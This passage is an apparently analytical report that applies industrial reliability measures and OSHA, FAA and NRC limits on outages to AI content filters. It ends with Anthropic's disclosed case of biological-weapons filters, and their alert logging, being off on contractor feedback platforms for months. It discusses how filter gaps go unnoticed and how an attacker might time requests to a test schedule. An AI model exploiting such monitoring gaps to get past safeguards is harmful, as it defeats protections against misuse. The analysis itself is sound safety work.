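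Real tests also miss some faults. Lundteigen notes that engineers can test shutdown valves one at a time, but often cannot shut down a whole plant to test all the valves drawing on the same hydraulic supply at once. She gives 85% to 95% as an example of the share of silent failures a test finds. Suppose a monthly test of the equipment above finds 90% of them, and the other 10% stay hidden until the operator replaces the equipment after ten years. The detectable faults contribute 0.0033 to PFDavg and the others contribute 0.044. The total of 0.047 is slightly worse than the figure for a perfect test once a year, so running an incomplete test more often achieves little.

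Repair time counts towards PFDavg only if the plant keeps running during the repair, but it can then contribute more than undetected failures do. Lundteigen and Rausand work through a case of two identical devices, either of which is enough to protect the plant. The operator tests both once a year, and a repair takes a month. Undetected failures contribute 0.000026. If the operator disconnects both devices whenever one needs repair and keeps the plant running, repairs add 0.0015, more than fifty times as much. Leaving the working device in service reduces the contribution from repairs to 0.000037, and stopping the plant removes it.

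Adding devices helps less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest, because some causes disable all of them at once. In a comparison by Lundteigen, one device with yearly tests has a PFDavg of 0.0044, and two fully independent devices have 0.000026. If 5% of each device's failures come from a shared cause, the figure for two devices rises to 0.00024, about nine times as high. A third device reduces it only to 0.00022, and a fourth makes almost no difference.

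### Why the measure changes when demands are frequent

In low-demand mode, engineers estimate the number of accidents a year by multiplying PFDavg by the number of demands a year. King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* shows that this overestimates accidents when demands are frequent. In its example, a safety function has one dangerous failure in 25 years, or 0.04 a year, and is tested every year, so its PFDavg is 0.02. With one demand in ten years, the multiplication gives 0.002 accidents a year, or one in 500 years, which is reasonable. With 100 demands a year, it gives two accidents a year, which is impossible if the function fails only once in 25 years and the first accident reveals the failure and leads to a repair.

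King uses a formula that respects this limit. With D demands a year and T years between tests, the number of accidents a year is

λ(1 − exp(−DT / 2)),

where λ is now the number of dangerous failures a year. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one demand arrives while a failure is still hidden, if it stays hidden for the average time of half a test interval. Analog Devices' *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters* calls this the Henley–Kumamoto equation. King's function gives these results:

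| Demands a year | Accidents a year, by multiplying PFDavg by demands | Accidents a year, by King's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.04 |

When demands are much rarer than tests, testing usually reveals a failure before a demand occurs, so more frequent tests prevent accidents. When demands are much more frequent than tests, a demand occurs after nearly every silent failure before a test can reveal it. The accident rate then equals the rate of dangerous failures, which PFH measures. Testing a single device more often makes little difference in this case unless tests become about as frequent as demands.

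Frequent demands also make reported faults more important. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Calculation of PFH*, consider a function with one demand a week and a 24-hour repair time. The chance that a demand arrives before the repair is complete is about 14%. They would have the equipment stop the process automatically when it detects its own fault.

The low-demand levels would also permit far too many accidents if engineers applied them to safety functions that are needed often. Analog Devices gives the example of a machine whose safety function gets one demand an hour. If the function failed on one demand in ten, as SIL 1 allows, there would be an accident about once a shift.

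### The dividing line at one demand a year

*Hardware Reliability Metrics*, from Analog Devices, describes a single device whose rating appears to drop when demands fall below one a year, although the two columns of the SIL table agree at that rate and the rating should stay roughly the same. The device has a life of 20 years, no proof tests and a silent failure rate of just under 10⁻⁷ an hour. With slightly more than one demand a year, its PFH puts it within SIL 3. With slightly fewer, the engineer has to use PFDavg, which is half the failure rate multiplied by 20 years. The result is about 0.009, which is only SIL 2. To return to SIL 3, the device would need about a tenth of its present failure rate, even though it now has to act less often.

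The jump comes from using the PFDavg formula outside its valid range. Multiplying PFDavg by the demand rate assumes that a failure goes undetected for half the test interval, which is ten years here. With one demand a year, a demand would reveal the failure after about a year. The calculation therefore overstates the accident rate about tenfold. Part 6 of IEC 61508 warns that the expected time between demands should be at least ten times the test interval. For a device with no tests in 20 years, that means no more than one demand in 200 years.

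Researchers in Norway have criticised the distinction between low- and high-demand functions. Hokstad (2014), in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, calls it "somewhat arbitrary". He derives a version of PFDavg that depends on the demand rate, assuming that each demand also serves as a test. He would use either this measure or the rate of accidents for both low- and high-demand functions, and keep PFH mainly for continuous ones. Jin, Lundteigen and Rausand (2011), in *Reliability performance of safety instrumented systems*, also find the classification hard to justify, and object that the usual formulas cannot capture the combined effect of tests and successful responses to demands. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, however, found the PFD formulas usable between the two modes,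 though increasingly pessimistic as demands become more frequent.

Under an older rule, described in the thesis *Reliability assessment of safety instrumented systems operating in high demand mode*, a function was high-demand if demands came more than once a year or more than twice as often as tests. The second criterion reflects the reason for changing the measure much better than a fixed number of demands does. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) traces that criterion to the 1998 edition of IEC 61508 and calls it outdated, partly because operators can count demands as tests.

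They object that IEC 61511 allows either PFH or PFDavg in high-demand mode without explaining how to choose between them. The choice can change the required SIL and the amount of testing. In King's case study, the pressure protection on a drum that collects waste gas faces about 22 demands a year. He calculates that the drum needs SIL 1 protection if PFH is used and SIL 2 if PFDavg is used. SIL 2 costs more to design and maintain and is unnecessary there.

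Lundteigen and colleagues examine a similar drum and calculate how often the operator would have to test the protection to meet a PFDavg target. Two demands a year would require 3.6 tests a year, and twenty demands would require 36. If the tolerable accident rate were ten times lower, twenty demands a year would require 359 tests. They consider this unrealistic because so many tests would disrupt the plant and wear out the valves. The PFH formula for the same equipment does not include the test interval, so it gives no guidance on testing. They recommend developing a method that gives credit for successful responses as well as regular tests.

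### Applying the measures to a content filter

None of these works deals with content filters, so what follows is an original adaptation with invented figures.

A filter that faces 100 dangerous requests a year is far over the dividing line, so IEC 61508 would rate it by PFH. But PFH counts failures without regard to how long they last. That makes sense for a valve, because the first demand after a failure causes an accident, which reveals the failure, and the operator then repairs the valve or shuts the plant. When a filter fails, dangerous requests can keep getting through, because an unfiltered answer to one looks like any other answer and doesn't reveal the failure. Even if somebody used such an answer to cause a disaster, that might happen months later, and investigators might never connect it to the filter.

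The expected number of dangerous requests that go unfiltered in a year is therefore

failures per year × mean duration in years × dangerous requests per year.

Multiplying the first two factors gives the share of time the filter is down. If only tests reveal its failures, that share is PFDavg. The same calculation gave King an impossible result for his safety function, but for a filter the result is possible. If a filter fails silently once in 25 years, is tested yearly and receives 100 dangerous requests a year, it lets through an average of two of them a year. That average comes from a failure about once in 25 years, which lasts six months on average and lets through about 50 dangerous requests. In nearly all the other years, the filter lets through none.

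The next table shows the effect of the failure's duration. In each row, the filter fails completely once a year and faces 100 dangerous requests a year, at times unrelated to the failure. The third column gives the level that the PFDavg bands would assign if the number of demands did not matter.

| How the failure comes to light | Mean time off | Level by PFDavg | Dangerous requests unfiltered a year |
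|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm, with the filter back in an hour | 1 hour | SIL 3 | 0.01 |
| A daily test | 12 hours | SIL 2 | 0.14 |
| A weekly test | 3.5 days | SIL 2 | 0.96 |
| A monthly test | 15 days | SIL 1 | 4.2 |

PFH is the same in all four rows. One failure a year is about 0.00011 an hour, eleven times the limit for even SIL 1. An alarm reduces the number of unfiltered requests by a factor of 365 compared with a monthly test, but a developer who looked only at PFH would conclude that the filter was hopeless and that better detection could not help. PFDavg reflects the improvement but does not measure how many dangerous requests arrive. If there were 10,000 a year instead of 100, about one a year would go unfiltered even in the first row, where the filter reaches SIL 3.

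The frequency of failures still matters for some harms. If any unfiltered answer were certain to cause a catastrophe, there could be no more catastrophes than filter failures, much as with a valve, provided that the developer recognised the cause and restored the filter at once. Usually, most unfiltered answers would cause no harm, and the risk would then be almost proportional to how long the filter was down. If one unfiltered request in a thousand led to a catastrophe, there would be about one catastrophe in 240 years with the monthly test and about one in 88,000 years with the alarm.

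Hokstad's idea that demands can serve as tests is also useful for a busy filter, because a complete failure can be noticed quickly when the flags stop. If the filter flagged 0.05% of exchanges, as Cunningham and colleagues' final system did, a service with a million exchanges a day would see about 500 flags a day, or one every three minutes. An hour without any would be strong evidence that the filter had stopped working. Partial failures are harder to notice. If a filter stopped recognising requests in one rarely used language, the total number of flags would hardly change, and a route that never had a filter would produce no drop at all.

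### Assumptions that do not carry over to software

The formula λτ/2 describes hardware that fails at random at a constant rate. IEC 61508 separates random hardware failures from systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design or operation, and it classes every software failure as systematic. Filters tend to stop working because someone released a faulty update or launched a new route without connecting them. Such failures cluster around changes, so for software the timing of tests can matter more than their average frequency. If an update breaks a filter on the second day of a month, a test on the first of each month will not find the failure for four weeks, while a test right after every update would find it within minutes.

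*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that statistics still have a place in judging software, even though a program that fails on a particular input will always fail on it. The inputs may arrive at random, so failures can have a meaningful probability. The chapter distinguishes this probability from PFDavg, which measures whether a function is available. A program that is always running but gives the wrong result for one input in fifty has a PFDavg of zero and a 2% chance of failing on each demand. In a filter, such failures are misses, so evaluators would have to measure its sensitivity separately from its availability.

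The usual calculation assumes that a repaired device is the same device in new condition, so its earlier record is still evidence about it. The chapter argues that when engineers correct a fault in software, the changed program is a new item. Ten faultless months before an update are therefore weak evidence about the filter after it. However, software can be tested more often than valves because tests don't wear it out. Lundteigen and colleagues considered 359 tests a year unrealistic for a pressure system, but a filter could be tested that often, since it is less than once a day.

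Even for industrial equipment, Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, warn that uncritical calculations can produce very good but highly unrealistic figures. They treat the results as a way to compare designs and follow trends, not as true values. The table above can likewise be used to compare alarms and tests, but its SIL labels cannot be used to certify a filter.

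The demand rate is another weak point. The consultancy exida's *The Unverifiable Demand Rate* argues that process plants rely on a predicted rate that nobody can check before operation begins, and that accidents can exceed the tolerable limit if the true rate is higher. AI developers have the same difficulty because they can only guess at the number of dangerous requests.

Finally, the calculations assume that the timing of demands is unrelated to failures, but people can choose when to send a request. Even someone who cannot tell whether the filter is working can improve their odds by knowing the test schedule. With the silent failure rate of 0.00001 an hour and yearly tests, a request sent at a random time has a 4.4% chance of arriving while the filter is off. Just before a test, the chance is about 8.8%.

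## Averages, peak limits and permitted outages in safety regulation

The measures in IEC 61508 are averages over years of operation, so they do not limit how long a single lapse may last or how dangerous it may be. American regulators of workplaces, airliners and nuclear reactors have all had to decide whether to add such a limit. Their decisions depend on whether the harm builds up slowly or comes at once, and on how much protection remains during the lapse.

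### Eight-hour averages and short-term limits

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits workers' average exposure to many airborne chemicals over an eight-hour shift. The employer multiplies each concentration by the hours a worker spends at it, adds the results and divides by eight. In an example from the rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a worker spends two hours at 150 parts per million (ppm), two at 75 and four at 50. The average is 81.25 ppm, which is acceptable if the limit is 100 ppm, even though the worker spent a quarter of the shift at one and a half times that limit.

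A limit on this kind of average rests on the assumption that harm depends on the total amount a worker breathes in. It therefore permits both eight hours at 100 ppm and fifteen minutes at 3,200 ppm followed by clean air, since the total is the same. But for a gas that burns the lungs, the short exposure is worse.

OSHA gives some substances a ceiling, which a worker's exposure may not exceed at any time. *Air contaminants*, a version of the rule from the 1970s, gives the example of boron trifluoride, a corrosive gas. Clean air in the afternoon does not undo a burn from the morning, so averaging the two serves no purpose. The ceiling applies to each exposure, but an employer can apply it only as finely as the instruments allow. J. J. Keller's *Key definitions* explains that where instant monitoring is not feasible, the employer uses a 15-minute average, which must stay below the limit throughout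 the working day.

Benzene, a component of petrol and an industrial solvent, has both an average and a short-term limit. OHS (2022), a trade magazine, reports that OSHA set its original limit of 10 ppm because of benzene's link to aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells, and the risk of cancer. These diseases usually follow long exposure, which is a reason to limit the average. The present rule, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, limits exposure to an average of 1 ppm over eight hours and 5 ppm over any 15 minutes.

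The eight-hour limit alone would let a worker spend fifteen minutes at 32 ppm if the air was clean for the rest of the shift. Under both limits, a worker can spend at most 96 minutes at 5 ppm. The total amount of benzene is the same in both cases, so the short-term limit would be redundant if harm depended only on the total. It makes sense if heavy exposure does more harm than the same amount breathed over a longer time. It also gives employers a reason to control brief, dirty jobs such as cleaning a tank, which can leave the eight-hour average within its limit.

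The short-term limit is still an average, but over a period 32 times shorter. One minute at 75 ppm and fourteen minutes of clean air would comply with it. Shortening the period reduces the size of the burst that an average can mask, but it will still mask some bursts until the period is as short as the time the harm takes to occur.

OSHA's older benzene limits, which still apply to a few exempt industries, set an average of 10 ppm and a ceiling of 25 ppm, but allow exposure to reach 50 ppm for up to ten minutes in a shift. Under OSHA's 1970s text, lower exposure during the rest of the shift must compensate for the peak. Ten minutes at 50 ppm use up about a tenth of the shift's allowance, so the remaining 470 minutes must average no more than about 9.1 ppm. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) sets limits for other substances in the same way, with a ceiling and, for some of them, a brief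 permitted peak above it. OSHA thus allows lower exposure to make up for a peak only if the peak stays within limits on concentration and duration.

An employer must mark off a regulated area and restrict access to it wherever the benzene concentration exceeds either limit or can reasonably be expected to, even if no one has yet breathed too much.

### A hearing protector taken off for 48 minutes

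Noise usually damages hearing over years, and OSHA limits it mainly by an average. The limit is 90 dBA (decibels weighted to match the ear's sensitivity) over eight hours. The permitted time halves with each 5 dB increase, so a worker may spend four hours at 95 dBA or two hours at 100. Steady noise may not exceed 115 dBA even briefly. Under the rule, impact noise, such as a hammer blow, should also not peak above 140 dB, since one very loud bang can injure an ear at once. When the average reaches 85 dBA, the employer must start a programme of hearing tests and make protectors available.

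Suppose a worker has a protector that reduces noise by 30 dB and takes it off for 10% of the shift, or 48 minutes. Every 10 dB is a tenfold change in sound energy, so the protector lets through one-thousandth of the energy while it is on. If the noise is steady all day, the share of its energy that reaches the ear is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009.

That is about a tenth of the energy, or a reduction of 10 dB. A much weaker 10 dB device worn all day would have protected the worker just as well. The 48 unprotected minutes account for 99% of the energy that reaches the ear.

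This is the formula 1 − cs from the section on part-time safeguards, with 90% coverage and 99.9% sensitivity. The next table gives the effective reduction for three protectors.

| Time without the protector | 20 dB protector | 30 dB protector | 40 dB protector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 dB | 30 dB | 40 dB |
| 1% of the shift (about 5 minutes) | 17.0 dB | 19.6 dB | 20.0 dB |
| 5% (24 minutes) | 12.3 dB | 12.9 dB | 13.0 dB |
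| 10% (48 minutes) | 9.6 dB | 10.0 dB | 10.0 dB |

A comfortable 20 dB hearing protector worn all day protects as well as a 40 dB one taken off for five minutes. Someone who takes the protector off for 10% of the shift gains almost nothing from one with a higher decibel rating.

Even when harm accumulates, a gap in protection can account for most of it, and an average shows this only if it averages the right quantity. A worker who wears a 30 dB hearing protector 90% of the time gets a real reduction of only about 10 dB, because most of the sound energy reaches the ear during the other 10%. The average energy reaching the ear predicts the harm, while the 90% figure and the average of the decibels, 27 dB, both make the protection look better than it is.

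Even that result depends on a judgement about how much more harmful louder noise is. The calculation assumes that equal amounts of sound energy do equal harm, so a minute of noise that is 30 dB louder counts as 1,000 times as harmful. Under OSHA's rule, which halves the permitted time for every 5 dB increase, it counts as only 64 times as harmful, and the same worker gets an effective reduction of nearly 16 dB.

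The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a government research institute, recommends a stricter limit than OSHA's: 85 dBA over eight hours, with the permitted time halving for every 3 dB increase. This closely follows the equal-energy principle. In a workshop at 100 dBA, OSHA permits two hours without protection, so a worker exposed for 48 minutes uses 40% of the day's allowance. NIOSH would permit only 15 minutes, so the same exposure would be more than three times the limit.

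The result also depends on where the worker takes the protector off. Spending 48 minutes without it would do no harm in a quiet canteen, but next to the loudest machine, where people may remove protectors to hear each other speak, it would be worse than the table suggests.

### Average probability per flight hour

An aircraft manufacturer has to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that failures with worse effects are less likely. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, gives approximate upper limits on the probability of failure per flight hour.

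| Class of failure | Effect | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, or distress and possible injuries to passengers | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The FAA treats these figures as aids to judgement. A calculation that meets them supports a design but is not necessarily sufficient evidence for it. Whatever the calculated probability, the manufacturer must also ensure that no single failure leads to a catastrophe.

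To find the average, engineers work out the probability of the failure on each flight in the aircraft's life, then divide the mean of those probabilities by the average flight length, according to *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* on the anonymous engineering site MathPages. A flight that begins with a failed backup goes into the average along with thousands on which the backup works.

Suppose an airliner can safely lose its main hydraulic pump as long as a backup pump works. The main pump fails once in 100,000 flight hours. The backup can fail without anyone on board knowing, and one flight in 10,000 takes off without a working backup. The average risk of losing both pumps is therefore 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which meets the target for catastrophic failures. But people on a flight without a working backup face a risk of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, 10,000 times the average.

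FAA (2006) called this "specific risk", meaning the risk an aircraft runs under certain conditions, such as after a hidden failure, rather than its average risk. The FAA asked a group of manufacturers and regulators for a common way of handling specific risk. In 2010 the group defined it as the risk on a given flight due to a particular condition. The group was most concerned about flights on which one more failure would cause a catastrophe, and flights on which the risk exceeded the average targets for hazardous or catastrophic failures.

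One can reasonably argue against limiting specific risk. The expected number of accidents depends on the average, so if the average is low enough, a further limit may add inspections and equipment without preventing a measurable number of crashes. The group did not identify a measurable safety benefit from its recommendations. It argued mainly for consistency, because manufacturers and regulators had been negotiating limits for the risk after a hidden failure case by case, and these ranged from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶. The group agreed on how to treat equipment known to be broken, but its report includes dissenting opinions from seven members on hidden failures.

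The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that eventually followed, went further, stating that accidents and incidents had occurred partly because design standards did too little to control hidden failures. An average is also only as reliable as the figures used to calculate it. If an aircraft flew without its backup on one flight in ten, its designer could still meet the 10⁻⁹ target by claiming that the main pump failed only once in 100 million hours. No practical test could confirm that claim.

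### The 1-in-1,000 limit on hidden failures

The FAA's rule took effect in September 2024 and applies to new designs of large passenger aircraft. Its section 25.1309(b)(5) covers any catastrophe that could result from two failures, either of which could remain hidden for more than one flight, as in the pump example above.

For each combination, the manufacturer must show that adding further protection, such as a fault monitor or a third pump, is impractical. It must also show that once any single hidden failure has occurred, the chance of a catastrophe from the remaining failures is "remote", which corresponds to about 10⁻⁵ or less per flight hour. An active failure is one that takes effect when it happens, such as the loss of the main pump in flight. For any one active failure, the probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with it must add up to no more than 1 in 1,000. These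 requirements apply in addition to the average of 10⁻⁹.

The next table shows four designs with the same average. Its figures use the same simplification as the FAA's example, which multiplies the probability of the hidden failure by the risk that remains after it.

| Chance that the backup has already failed | Risk per flight hour once it has | Average risk per flight hour | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
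| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ | No, the backup is unavailable too often |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ | No, the flight without a backup is too dangerous |

All four would pass if the average were the only limit. The two extra limits stop a manufacturer from offsetting a very unreliable backup with a very reliable main pump, or the reverse.

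For hidden failures in general, the FAA accepts a simple limit on how long one may persist. The failure rate multiplied by the longest time the failure could go unnoticed (λτ, the peak of the sawtooth in the previous section) should not exceed 1 in 1,000. If a backup fails silently once in 100,000 flight hours, the airline has to check it at least every 100 flight hours. PFDavg is half of λτ, so an engineer who applied the same limit to PFDavg could allow 200 hours between checks. The FAA's method keeps the chance of a failed backup within the limit even on the last flight before a check.

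The agency prefers that manufacturers not rely on such checks. In its guidance, it asks them to detect hidden failures with automatic monitors where these are practical and reliable. Its second choice is a test that the system runs at startup or the pilots run before the first flight of the day, and its last is scheduled maintenance at long intervals. Monitors can fail too, so manufacturers must treat the loss of a warning as a failure in its own right. If an unannounced failure would be catastrophic, the chance that the system and its warning both fail must meet the target for catastrophes.

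The FAA's 2022 proposal would have applied the 1-in-1,000 limit to every hidden failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome. The electronics maker Garmin objected that the limit would then apply even if a catastrophe required three or four further failures. The FAA agreed and kept the binding limit only for combinations of two failures. It requires manufacturers to eliminate other hidden failures where practical and otherwise to minimize how long they stay hidden.

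A manufacturer can avoid even this duty by showing that the aircraft would still meet the average targets if the hidden failure had already occurred. Clymer and colleagues' test of a month without working AI safeguards follows the same reasoning. In both cases, a safeguard may go a long time without working only if its absence would make little difference.

Frequent checks can create risks that a probability calculation may leave out. The FAA notes that meeting the 1 in 1,000 limit can require mechanics to do complicated work beside the runway between flights, where they are more likely to make mistakes. It may then be safer to wait until the aircraft reaches a proper maintenance facility, even though any failure will stay hidden for longer.

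### Flying with equipment known to be broken

When a crew knows that something is broken, the airline can decide whether to fly and under what restrictions by consulting its minimum equipment list, which names the items that may be out of order at take-off. The airline draws up this list from a master list that the FAA approves for each type of aircraft. An entry may require the crew to fly lower, avoid icing conditions or check another system before departure.

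Most entries also set a repair deadline. In the American system, category B items allow three days, category C ten days and category D 120 days, not counting the day the fault was recorded. Category A items have their own deadlines. Unless the rules permit an extension, an airline that misses the deadline must ground the aircraft, however often the item has worked over the past year.

In 2006 the FAA asked the working group to examine the questions behind these deadlines: whether the aircraft would remain safe after the next most critical failure, what restrictions the crew needed, how reliable the remaining critical parts were and how long the exposure could last. These questions concern the aircraft's condition on a single flight, but for the numerical part of the assessment the group recommended a method that would preserve average reliability across the fleet. It used the calculation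 to support engineers' judgement about each item. Known faults are therefore subject to a deadline and to restrictions on the individual flight, but there is no numerical limit on that flight's risk comparable to 1 in 1,000.

The 2024 rule is stricter when the broken equipment affects the loads on the aircraft's structure. Some airliners, for example, move their control surfaces automatically to reduce the strain on the wings in gusts. Without that system the same wing has less strength to spare. The manufacturer works out how much extra strength the structure needs from

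Q = T × P,

where P is the probability of the failure per hour and T is the average time the aircraft spends in the failed condition. If the system fails once in 100,000 hours and stays out of action for 50 hours on average, Q is 0.0005. A lower Q can justify a smaller strength margin, so this part of the rule rewards quick repairs.

If the system fails more than once in 1,000 flight hours, the structure must have the full margin of 1.5 times the expected maximum load, however brief each failure is. The crew must also receive a warning about any failure that reduces the margin below 1.25. An airline may fly with such a system already broken only under conditions in the master list that keep the structure strong enough for that flight and for any further failure during it.

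### Allowed outage times in nuclear plants

A nuclear reactor has duplicate safety systems, such as two diesel generators that can each power the cooling pumps if outside electricity fails. Operators sometimes have to take one out of service for testing or repair while the reactor is running. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) controls this through limiting conditions for operation, which specify the minimum equipment and performance that safe operation requires. If a plant no longer meets one of these conditions, section 50.36 of the federal nuclear regulations requires the operator to shut the reactor down or take the remedial action that the plant's technical specifications permit.

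That action usually has a deadline, called the allowed outage time or, in newer technical specifications, the "completion time" (NRC 1998). Under the NRC's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors, an operator that loses one diesel generator generally has 72 hours to restore it. If both are out, the operator has two hours to restore one. An operator that misses the deadline must begin shutting down the reactor.

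The limit is 72 hours with one generator out, when a power failure would be dangerous only if the other generator also failed, but two hours with both out, because the plant has then lost its main source of emergency power. The NRC still allows those two hours because shutting down a reactor that has no standby generator carries some risk, and a quick repair may be safer.

An operator can ask the NRC for a longer outage time. NRC's *Regulatory Guide 1.177, Revision 2* (2021) is the current guide for such requests. The main measure of risk is the core damage frequency, which is the expected number of accidents per year in which the reactor's fuel is badly damaged. The risk added by one outage is

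(frequency with the equipment out − normal frequency) × duration of the outage.

The normal frequency already includes the time that equipment usually spends out of service. Under the guide, the added probability of core damage from a single outage counts as small if it is below one in a million. For a large early release of radioactive material, the threshold is one in ten million.

An invented plant has a normal core damage frequency of 0.00002 a year, or once in 50,000 years. With one diesel generator out, the frequency rises to 0.00012 a year. A three-day outage therefore adds 0.0001 × 3/365, or about 0.8 in a million, to the probability of core damage, which is within the guideline of one in a million. A 14-day outage would add 3.8 in a million. The longest outage within the guideline is about three and a half days.

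During the outage, the plant is six times as dangerous as usual, but one such outage raises its average core damage frequency for the year by only about 4%. A regulator who looked only at the yearly average would hardly notice the outage.

The yearly figure is needed too, because an allowed outage time applies to each outage separately. Four three-day outages in a year would each add 0.8 in a million to the annual risk, for a total of more than three in a million. The NRC therefore considers both the risk of a single outage and the increase in average yearly risk when an outage time is to be changed permanently. Under its broader guide to risk-based decisions, a yearly increase of less than one in a million counts as very small.

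Neither figure is enough on its own. *Risk-Informed Methodology for decision-making on Technical Specifications Allowed Outage Times* (Authén and Cederhorn, 2024) combines calculations like those in the NRC's guide with a qualitative risk analysis. Engineers call a plant's outage times balanced if the riskiest outages have the shortest deadlines.

The same calculation works for an AI filter. With the earlier invented figures of 100 dangerous requests a year and one catastrophe per thousand unfiltered ones, running without the filter risks 0.1 catastrophes a year. A three-hour outage therefore adds a risk of about 34 in a million. Keeping the added risk below one in a million would limit the outage to about five minutes, unless the developer closed the service until the filter was working again. This method ties the length of a permitted outage to the danger during it, but the NRC chose its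 figure for reactors, so AI developers can't simply adopt it as their limit.

### Assessing the risk before maintenance

Allowed outage times deal mostly with one piece of equipment or system at a time. A plant could have a generator, a pump and a valve out together, each within its own deadline, and be in far more danger than any of those deadlines allows for. Section 50.65(a)(4) of the nuclear regulations addresses this by requiring the operator to assess and manage the increase in risk that maintenance, including tests, may cause before starting the work. The operator may limit the assessment to equipment that a risk analysis has shown to be significant for public health and safety.

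Suppose an important pump in the invented plant is also out, and the two outages together raise the core damage frequency to 0.005 a year. Three days in this condition would add about 41 in a million to the probability of core damage, roughly 50 times as much as the generator outage alone. The operator could avoid this by working on the pump and the generator at different times.

If both were out for only one hour, the added risk would be about 0.6 in a million, which looks acceptable. But for that hour the plant would be 250 times as dangerous as usual. Industry guidance that the NRC endorses therefore also covers the level of risk during the work, and advises operators to consider carefully before they voluntarily enter any condition in which the core damage frequency exceeds 0.001 a year, even briefly. The guidance calls for extra precautions if the whole job would add more than one in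 a million to the probability of core damage, and normally advises against voluntary work that would add more than ten in a million.

The limit on the level of risk is useful because the product of risk and time depends on an estimate of the time, which may be wrong. A planned hour may turn into a day if a part does not fit or a mechanic finds a second fault.

Maintenance takes equipment out of service, but skipping it leads to more failures. The same section of the regulations requires operators to balance the two. An average over a long period is the right tool for that, since operators need to compare the hours of planned unavailability with the hours of failure that maintenance prevents.

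### When regulators use only one kind of limit

In its general table, OSHA limits many chemicals only by an eight-hour average and others only by a ceiling. A ceiling also limits the average, because a worker whose exposure never exceeds 1 ppm cannot average more than 1 ppm. An average limits peaks only weakly, as the 3,200 ppm example shows, so it is safer to rely on a ceiling alone than on an average alone. For benzene, a ceiling of 1 ppm would have made the average unnecessary, but it would also have forbidden short peaks in shifts with a low total exposure. Setting both an average and a higher limit on peaks lets a regulator allow modest peaks but not large ones.

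In aviation, the 1-in-1,000 limit does not apply to failures that would be hazardous but not catastrophic, or to catastrophes that need three or more failures. For these, only the limit on the average and the general duty to minimise hidden failures apply. The FAA considered a proposal with specific criteria for hidden failures that could have hazardous effects, but left it out of the guidance because the 2010 group had not examined it.

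Even the strictest of these regulators permit some time without full protection, usually because something else still protects people, such as a second generator that is running or a main pump that has not failed. The NRC shortens the permitted time from three days to two hours when the second generator is also lost. An AI model whose filter is down still has its trained refusals, but they are weak enough that its situation is closer to the loss of both generators.

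| What the regulator limits | Quantity averaged | Period | Limit on a peak or a single outage | Action required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | Concentration in the air, at most 1 ppm | Eight-hour shift | 5 ppm over any 15 minutes | Mark off the area and restrict access |
| Chemicals with a ceiling | None | None | The ceiling at all times, or as a 15-minute average if instant monitoring is not feasible | Keep exposure below the ceiling |
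| Noise | Sound level, at most 90 dBA | Eight hours | 115 dBA for steady noise; advisory peak of 140 dB for impacts | Start hearing tests and offer protectors from an average of 85 dBA |
| Hidden aircraft failures that are one failure from catastrophe | Probability of catastrophe per flight hour, about 10⁻⁹ | All flights in the aircraft's life | 1 in 1,000 for the hidden failures; about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for the risk that remains | Add protection where practical; otherwise check at fixed intervals |
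| Known aircraft faults | Reliability across the fleet, as support for judgement | Life of the fleet | Usually 3, 10 or 120 days | Follow the restrictions; repair in time or ground the aircraft |
| Nuclear safety equipment out of service | Core damage frequency | One year | A deadline for each outage, such as 72 hours; about one in a million added risk when setting it | Restore the equipment or shut down |
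| Nuclear maintenance | Core damage frequency, added up over the job | Duration of the work | Special care above 0.001 a year, however short the job | Assess and manage the added risk before starting |

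## The filter that did not run on Anthropic's contractor platforms

The limits that regulators set on lapses apply to listed equipment, such as the items on an airline's minimum equipment list or the generators in a reactor's technical specifications. But a safeguard can also be missing from a place that nobody has listed. Anthropic disclosed the best documented case in AI on 14 August 2026 in its *Risk Report*, the company's second assessment of catastrophic risks from its models.

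Anthropic first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where people hired by outside vendors talk to models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, an average of some 2,700 each. According to The Next Web, the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

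The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these people. Anthropic now writes that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less capable class of attacker it worries about. In a footnote, it concedes that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. A job in red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to get harmful answers out of it, would have been enough.

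### One setting for blocking and recording

The filter did not run because of a setting meant only for internal use. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) explains that the setting turned off both the blocking and the log of the filter's alerts. In Anthropic's words, flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The people who review alerts therefore could not tell a platform without a filter from one without misuse. The difference was visible only in the raw transcripts, which nobody had a reason to open.

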